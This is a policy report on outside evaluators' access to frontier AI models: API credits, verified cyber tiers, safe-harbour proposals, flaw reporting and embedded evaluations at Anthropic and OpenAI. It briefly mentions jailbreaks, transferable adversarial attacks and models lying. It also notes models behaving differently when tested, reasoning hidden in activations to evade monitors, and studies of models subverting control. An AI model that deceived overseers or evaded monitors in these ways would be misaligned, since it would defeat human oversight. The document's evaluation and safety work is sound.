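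Some audits may not need the more sensitive functions. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internals when measuring a model's bias between two groups, but seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer passing off a false response as the model's own. For detecting lies by four open-weight language models, access to a single hidden layer (one stage of the network's processing) provided most of the benefit of access.

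A developer could use results like these to negotiate access, for example by offering extra free queries to a team auditing for bias and the activations from one layer to a team studying lies. But the bias and false-response experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the trade-offs could be quite different on a frontier model.

A secure room at the developer's offices allows much deeper access. Brundage and colleagues compare it with the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where selected people examine confidential information under strict controls. The evaluator could read internal documents and examine a model's internals without being able to take them away, and wouldn't need their own secure facility. The terms of access can still limit what evaluators see. Goyal and colleagues report that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging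 Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

Secure rooms also favor people who can travel and spend weeks away. A firm can send an employee for a month, while a lecturer may be free only in the summer. Someone who can't get a visa or leave their family for weeks is excluded, however trustworthy they are. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers could also give auditors monitored company devices. This would help people who can't travel, but the developer would have less control over who else could see the screen.

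Confidential computing is meant to let a developer protect its model's weights without seeing the evaluator's questions, which would remove the main objection to logging. The test runs inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the tests, and only the agreed results come out. Brundage and colleagues describe trials of this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using OpenMined's PySyft software. The trials covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

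Enclaves work best for tests that the evaluator can plan in full. They are harder to use for exploratory work, where the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results and the two sides haven't agreed in advance which results may leave the enclave. A two-person team would also need either unusual technical skill or a ready-made service. Enclaves can also leak secrets through side-channel attacks, which infer them from signs such as timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues list these attacks among the risks of access to computing infrastructure.

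If all developers accepted the same security certificate, evaluators would still have to prove that they meet security requirements, but only once. With the hypothetical $50,000 assessment, an evaluator that works with four developers would pay $50,000 instead of $200,000. A team that works with one developer would save nothing, so the certificate would help established evaluators most. It could hurt the team with one developer if the common standard were stricter than the one it faces now. Developers could reduce this problem by creating levels of certification, with lighter requirements for querying a model than for changing its internals. A university could also obtain one certificate for all its researchers.

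Hurel and colleagues want shared standards for secure access, and found no international standard when they wrote. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader accreditation programme for auditors. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under others' supervision, which would give newcomers a way to gain experience. A certificate wouldn't have prevented the Irregular accidents unless someone had also checked the test set-ups, because a company can have excellent policies and still misconfigure a server.

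Under all these arrangements the developer can still refuse access, but its reasons would be easier to judge. If a developer turns away two academics because their university's network is insecure, the refusal may be reasonable. If it also refuses to let them work on the developer's machines, with no way to copy anything out, the network's security can't be the reason. The developer may be short of staff to host them, worried about what they would remember and tell a competitor, or unwilling to let them publish what they find.

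## How can a researcher without an invitation study a frontier model?

A researcher without an invitation can buy an account, apply for free credits, ask a developer to relax a model's safeguards, or download an open-weight model. Buying an account or downloading a model rarely needs anyone's approval, but the developer decides who gets credits or relaxed safeguards. With any of these routes, the researcher still can't see a closed model's activations. But the routes enlarge the pool of evaluators, because far more people can use them than could work inside a developer's offices.

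### Ordinary accounts

Anyone with a payment card in a supported country can usually start testing a released model the same day, though OpenAI also requires a government ID to unlock certain capabilities of its API. Researchers choose their own topics and can normally publish without asking the developer.

A researcher needs only an account to study whether a model gives good medical advice or flatters its users. Studying its safeguards is riskier. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions to obtain harmful output) without the company's prior authorisation. Anthropic can limit, suspend or close an account if it suspects a violation, and a banned user may not open another. Testing whether Claude's filters stop questions about nerve gas requires asking such questions, so a researcher could lose the account needed for that study and perhaps for other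 projects.

OpenAI also holds safety researchers to its ordinary usage policy. Those who think the company suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

### Free credits

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers free API credits, usually worth up to $1,000. The credits pay for models that any customer can already buy. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) rules out unreleased models and fine-tuning, and gives participants no exemption from the usage policy. Neither company's programme description gives the company a veto over what researchers publish.

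OpenAI requires applicants for credits to have an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and it checks that the institution is legitimate. A researcher who moves to another university has to apply again because the credits don't transfer. Anthropic lists no such requirement, but limits its credits to safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. Researchers working on other topics can still buy access at the normal price. Both programmes exclude people in countries where the company doesn't offer its API.

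OpenAI also encourages early-stage researchers to apply and is especially interested in people with little money or institutional support, a preference that works against established groups. But it reviews applications only once a quarter, while Anthropic reviews them monthly. Successful OpenAI applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after the review ends, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months, by which time OpenAI may have released a newer model.

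Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It doesn't reply to the people it turns down, and it reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason. OpenAI emails applicants after its review but doesn't promise an explanation. Anthropic may have too many applicants to answer them all, but without an explanation, a rejected researcher can't tell whether the problem was the proposal, the topic or the lack of a well-known name.

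One Anthropic rule openly favours people with connections. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek a usage policy exemption for them, while a stranger with an identical jailbreaking project can't use this route. The rule is sensible because the employee can vouch for the researcher, but it would also reward people the company already likes.

Anthropic directs other jailbreak researchers to a bounty, which pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Accepted participants get free access to a version that mirrors the company's most advanced released model and its filters, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, though Anthropic may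 publish what they submit. Keeping a working jailbreak secret protects the public. The case for secrecy is weaker after the fix, although the same trick might still work on another company's model.

The credits for studying Claude are also small compared with the credits for using it. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 per project to researchers who use Claude in their scientific work, and any researcher can apply. Anthropic says it awards safety researchers more than $1,000 only in rare cases.

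### Verified users

Since early 2026, some researchers have been able to get weaker safeguards by proving who they are. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now runs the program under the name Daybreak, which it also uses for its line of cybersecurity products. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program.

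Both companies designed these schemes for people who use a model to protect computer systems. The schemes can also help an evaluator tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to do it. The table compares the tiers open to individuals in late 2026.

| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations, and adults on an eligible paid plan |
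| Checks on individuals | Government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of their security work | Identity check and a physical security key |
| Newest models with relaxed safeguards | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| After a refusal | Can reapply after seven days | Can retry if the system offers it; support staff can't explain or override the decision |

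OpenAI's identity checks include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Where OpenAI offers Daybreak, which is not every region, these checks shouldn't trouble a careful independent researcher much.

The higher tiers are mostly closed to individuals. OpenAI reserves Daybreak Red for approved businesses and other large organisations. A few individuals may have access by exception, but nobody can apply for an exception. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test measures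 willingness more than skill, and only OpenAI has run it. But if the figures are roughly right, an individual with Blue who asks for advanced attacks will get almost nothing but refusals and learn little about how dangerous the model is.

Anthropic's middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations whose core work is offensive security. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year and show that it has two certified testers and recent client work. Every applicant must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and other security measures. A credit for finding a flaw is a fairly direct measure of competence, and a newcomer can earn one. But all these categories describe people who break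 into computer systems professionally, so although a university can apply, two academics who study AI models would struggle to fit any of them.

There is little evidence about who gets in. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The writer inferred from the early admissions that Anthropic favoured people with public work tied to a specific organisation. At OpenAI, a researcher who worked for a large company applied as an individual and was refused despite passing the identity check. Anthropic had admitted the same person immediately. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the researcher blamed a bug and said support staff couldn't escalate the case. These are only two anecdotes, and the second may reflect a bug rather than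 favouritism. OpenAI has since acknowledged a separate fault in its verification process, which led it to remove some individuals' Blue access and ask them to reapply.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), these organisations secured the world's most critical software, and early access gave them time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic chose them for the software they protected, not for their skill at evaluating AI models, so an independent researcher had no claim to a place.

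Anthropic then widened access in stages. By June, it had released Claude Fable 5, which made the underlying model broadly available but blocked cyber work that could serve attackers as well as defenders. In August, it began offering Mythos 5 inside security products that give customers a list of vulnerabilities or a suggested patch. These products are useful to a hospital, for example, but almost useless to an evaluator, because customers can't send the model their own prompts. In October, Anthropic began letting individuals apply for Mythos 5.1 through Defense Access.

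Independent researchers waited about six months for a route to a Mythos model with relaxed cyber safeguards. That model was a later version, so during those months they couldn't check Anthropic's claims about the original model's hacking skills. Glasswing members also kept their advantage in access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they move to the top tier without new approval for current models, while new applicants go through an in-depth review that involves the US government.

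OpenAI instead let ordinary customers use GPT-6 Astra but restricted certain functions. A researcher with an account can study Astra's behaviour in general, but its standard safeguards still apply to cyber requests. Blue relaxes them only for people in an organisation that already has Red. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red in every case, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. As a result, the tier open to individuals no longer covers the newest models. In June, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified users got relaxed safeguards on GPT-5.5, then a current general-purpose model. By late 2026, individuals could get them on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI has said it is working to extend relaxed access on Astra to Blue.

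Biology is even harder for outsiders. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements with the company, which excludes anyone working alone. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a biology programme for Mythos 5.1, developed with the US government, and promised to open enrolment to scientists soon.

### Open-weight models

Researchers can avoid all these checks by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. They get white-box access and as much time as they can pay for, and they don't risk an account ban. Licences can still impose conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

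The main drawback of using open-weight models is that researchers are studying a different model. Some results carry over. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to construct strings of text that defeated safety training, then found that the same strings often worked on closed models too. But they had to test the strings on the closed models to find that out, which the terms of service forbid. Testing an open-weight model also can't show whether the filters on GPT-6 Astra work.

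### The 2024 campaign for a safe harbour

Researchers complained about account bans and opaque access programmes well before the restricted releases. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Four of the seven had a researcher access programme. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and it found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

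The paper also reports bans during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one public case, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and the lost subscriptions and replacement accounts soon cost him hundreds of dollars.

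Longpre and colleagues argued that access programmes are prone to favouritism because a company chooses its own evaluators and doesn't have to explain its rejections. It can favour researchers who share its values or whom it already knows. They also reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, while people without connections might never hear back.

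The paper acknowledges most of the limits of this evidence. It came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protections they proposed. Overworked staff could explain some of the silence. The sample also left out people who had given up on safety research for fear of a ban, so it may have understated the problem. An impression of favouritism doesn't prove that it happened, though Anthropic's written exemption for its employees' collaborators shows that connections can matter.

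An open letter that accompanied the paper, signed by more than 100 people when it appeared in March 2024, asked companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and to use independent reviewers to judge applications for access. The paper calls the first protection a legal safe harbour and the second a technical safe harbour.

Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. In the United States, the promise would cover the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The company couldn't be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic both reserved at the time. Researchers could still be prosecuted, for example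 for making a model generate illegal images.

A researcher with a perfect legal defence can still lose their account. Under a technical safe harbour, the company promises not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers, with each institution answerable for misuse through its own API keys. The University of Michigan had already played this role for outside research on Meta's social media data. A company that refused to let others approve researchers could instead offer a transparent appeal to anyone it had suspended. Longpre and colleagues recognised that companies might pick only a few partner institutions and leave out those that criticised them. The arrangement would also do little for someone like Southen, who had no university backing.

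A separate petition asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress, who grants these exemptions, refused it on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, through terms of service and account bans, and not from section 1201. If that is right, an exemption would have helped few people, because only the companies, or a law that binds them, could reopen suspended accounts.

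### What developers have changed

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI made the most direct concession by extending its safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. OpenAI also promised suspended researchers an appeal, which partly provides a technical safe harbour, though OpenAI decides the appeals itself.

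Anthropic has added ways for researchers to get permission, but it still decides who gets it and keeps its general ban on unauthorised jailbreaking. Its bounty covers jailbreaks, its employees can sponsor exemptions, and its verification scheme relaxes safeguards for some security work. Google opened a dedicated bounty for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic still review their own applicants, so neither has adopted the letter's proposal for independent reviewers. Both have become much better at verifying applicants' identities. A passport check is harder to abuse than a judgement about whose research is worthwhile, because the result doesn't depend on whether the applicant has criticised the company. But the most useful permissions still depend on judgements about the research.

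### Would bad actors claim the protection?

Longpre and colleagues, following earlier work on social media research, argue that the protection of a safe harbour depends on how people behave, not on who they are. Researchers have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and usually keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days. If a dispute arises, they have to show that they met these conditions. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but someone who used a jailbreak to plan a crime would not meet the conditions and would lose the protection.

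This answers the objection well for lawsuits, which happen after the event anyway. It is less convincing for account bans, because a ban can stop an attack in progress. Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. If the company bans an attacker after 20 attempts, the attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding. If claiming to do research lets the attacker make 200 attempts, the chance rises to 87%. If the attacker is seeking instructions for a biological weapon, a review months later comes too late.

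A company can offer a technical safe harbour while keeping its filters on, and a determined attacker can already open new accounts after a ban. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and professional checks won't prevent all misuse, and says OpenAI combines them with other safeguards. Developers could combine a safe harbour with prior checks by protecting only accounts whose owners have proved their identity, keeping the filters on, and reviewing conduct afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic already run the necessary identity checks for security professionals. This seems enough for most research, and it would stop companies choosing researchers by affiliation or topic. The case for selecting people beforehand is stronger when a test requires a model with its biology or cyber safeguards removed.

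### Reporting a flaw

Outsiders also need somewhere to send what they find. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a form for security vulnerabilities and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for the whole industry. Researchers would file standardised flaw reports, and developers would run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

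An incident in June 2026 showed that the consequences of a report can depend heavily on who receives it. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one, and they reported it to the US Commerce Department. According to the Miami Herald (2026), an export control directive followed, and two of Anthropic's newest models went offline for every user within hours. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new safety classifier, and Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared framework for jailbreaks.

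Amazon is a large company with direct contacts in Washington, and it helped write the new framework. An independent researcher who found the same flaw could email Anthropic about it, but unless Anthropic had authorised the test beforehand, its usage policy would still allow it to close the researcher's account.

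## Which evaluators have developers let inside, and on what terms?

An invited evaluator can get things that nobody gets by opening an account or passing an identity check, including unreleased models, internal records and, since October 2026, a desk in the developer's offices. The developer decides whom to invite and largely sets the terms, so its invitations are the most direct evidence of which evaluators it favours.

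### From occasional tests to embedded evaluators

In 2024, outside evaluators rarely got a model before its release. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, despite a common belief that it had standing access to the big developers' models. The post found only one recent case of an evaluation group getting early access, in which Google DeepMind shared two Gemini models with outside testers who apparently included the UK AISI. The testers got the models with safety training in place and couldn't fine-tune them.

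Developers had reasons for inviting so few people. Anthropic said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. A commenter on the post recalled someone at one of the companies saying that external evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. The account is anonymous and second-hand, but it suggests that some developers thought they had little to learn from outsiders.

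By 2025, OpenAI was working with a wider group. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, that it had given early versions of its o3 model to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and the British and American government institutes. Anthropic gave METR less access to models at first but more to documents and people. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft internal critique, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

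In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot review of the models they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the companies had the right to approve the final text, but each could redact its non-public information. A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company left after METR found something unfavorable. METR said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

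The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 pushed developers to offer evaluators more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent observers work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Google and Meta later joined them in signing the voluntary White House Accord, which calls for independent evaluation, but Anthropic and OpenAI have the embedded programmes with the best-documented terms.

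### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic chose a commercial partner first. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Accenture's Faculty will test Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it said that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, compared with the $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months.

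On 18 September, the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". It said that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. Reuters reported that the letter also called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation, and that it had more than 200 signatories by October.

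Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass this test because it is so large, but a financially secure firm may still not want to embarrass a partner whose products it helps to sell.

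METR is funding its own work inside Anthropic, so it avoids this problem. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have still objected to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to two people familiar with the talks, the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

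Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

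Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's earlier contracts make the account plausible. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to submit any publication for written approval. They also make an unreleased model's outputs confidential, including anything an assessor discovers by using it. Findings about a version that OpenAI never releases could therefore stay confidential, although another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. OpenAI was still using an approval right in June 2026, when METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

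Developers don't necessarily use such rights to hide unfavorable findings. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was cut from its report on GPT-5: details of the checklist it had given OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. But readers have to take METR's word for that, and an evaluator may leave something out before the developer asks. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

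Trade secrets can also be relevant to safety. Suppose a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in readable text. This would make the model harder to monitor, so an evaluator would want to explain the design to the public, but competitors would want to know about it too. No contract can remove this conflict, so it matters who decides what gets published and whether the evaluator can object publicly.

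### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

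Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms are close to what Amodei promised, though a ban on seeing the architecture could matter a lot in a case like the one above.

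METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

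Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Inviting Hugging Face would at least extend the group beyond safety nonprofits and consultants.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a different question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

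Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align or control them, whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

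METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR can set its own priorities within that run, query saved versions of the model and read the monitoring records. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that this is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but hadn't settled its scope.

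Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. OpenAI and Transluce intend to have a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. It will also publish some findings. This seems closer to contract work than to an outside check. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer impartially.

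In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages.

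OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to one another.

The disagreement continued after the work began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the pilot too restricted to count as a proper embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was confining the work to "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. The article includes no reply from OpenAI to Apollo's complaint.

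### The arrangements compared

The developer chose the evaluator in all seven cases.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | Staff and duration | Depth of access | Off limits | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Staff not reported; investment planned over five years | Model tests and red-teaming; details unsettled in October | Not settled | More limited than METR's |
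| METR at Anthropic | METR | Six people; no end date reported | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | One chapter of a risk report | Material outside its narrow scope | Needs approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not reported | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Slack, unapproved staff, items withheld on agreed grounds | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
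| METR at OpenAI | METR | Staff and duration not reported | One large training run | Slack, other training runs | Not reported in detail |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests and selected models | Slack, unapproved models and staff | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Model internals during training | Slack | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |

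OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results.

At least five of the seven places went to organisations that had already worked with the same developer. METR had reviewed both companies' models, Apollo had run joint experiments with OpenAI, SecureBio had reviewed an Anthropic report, and Accenture was Anthropic's business partner. This is consistent with the charge that developers favour people they know. But these groups also have relevant experience, and a developer letting outsiders into its offices for the first time might sensibly start with people it trusts.

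However, developers don't seem to have chosen these evaluators for leniency. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they think someone is testing them, and METR had published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring.

### How the terms select evaluators

Access terms can exclude individual evaluators even after a developer has chosen their organisation. If OpenAI can approve individual team members, it could turn down a known critic and still name the organisation in its announcement. Mother Jones doesn't report that OpenAI has done this, and screening people who will handle secrets is reasonable. But the public would have trouble telling whether OpenAI refused someone for security or political reasons.

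According to Reuters, the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder to carry secrets to a competitor. If the rule applied to whole organisations, each could work with only one developer at a time, so METR couldn't work at both Anthropic and OpenAI as it does now. If it applied only to individuals, large groups would cope best. Two separate teams of six would take up about a quarter of METR's staff, while a research group with only six suitable people could serve just one developer at a time. Either version would also prevent anyone from comparing two companies' current practices at first hand.

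Anthropic has stricter publication rules for new evaluators and can hold back their reports, so a newcomer's public record may consist only of reports Anthropic was willing to approve. If Anthropic then promotes the evaluators with whom it has the best working relationship, those who reach the higher tiers may be the ones who gave it the least trouble, though it could equally promote evaluators for good work. Anthropic could make this easier to check by publishing its promotion criteria and letting evaluators say when it has refused them permission to publish. Still, a newcomer with a route into the higher tiers is better off than one with no access.

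The rules on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees make some findings easier to publish than others. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say that OpenAI refused to attest. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as fact. But if an employee says that a manager ignored a safety warning, Apollo may be unable to prove it without access to Slack. A technical finding, such as a model lying in a saved transcript, is much easier to confirm.

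An evaluator who specialises in how companies make decisions would therefore get little from these terms. The newsletter's author notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

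Time and usage limits affect ordinary pre-release tests as well as embedded work. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks, and researchers often have to share a single connection to the model that caps the number of requests. These limits favour evaluators who have a finished set of automated tests and can start within the hour. They also favour subjects that take few requests to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups equally share a connection that handles 200,000 requests a day for four days. Each group's 160,000 requests would cover 160,000 questions about the model's knowledge, but only 3,200 attempts at long tasks that take 50 requests per attempt, or ten attempts at each of 320 tasks.

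Evaluators may be unable to prepare a new test in that time, and preparing one can be expensive even with a generous deadline. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking skills would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks short windows, limited access and expensive tests result from a system in which companies take part voluntarily.

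Experienced evaluators also have an administrative advantage. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", that apply to model access, relationships with developers and funding. A newcomer can copy the policy, but METR developed its measures over years of handling such information, so a developer in a hurry will find METR easier to admit.

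### The Hugging Face investigation

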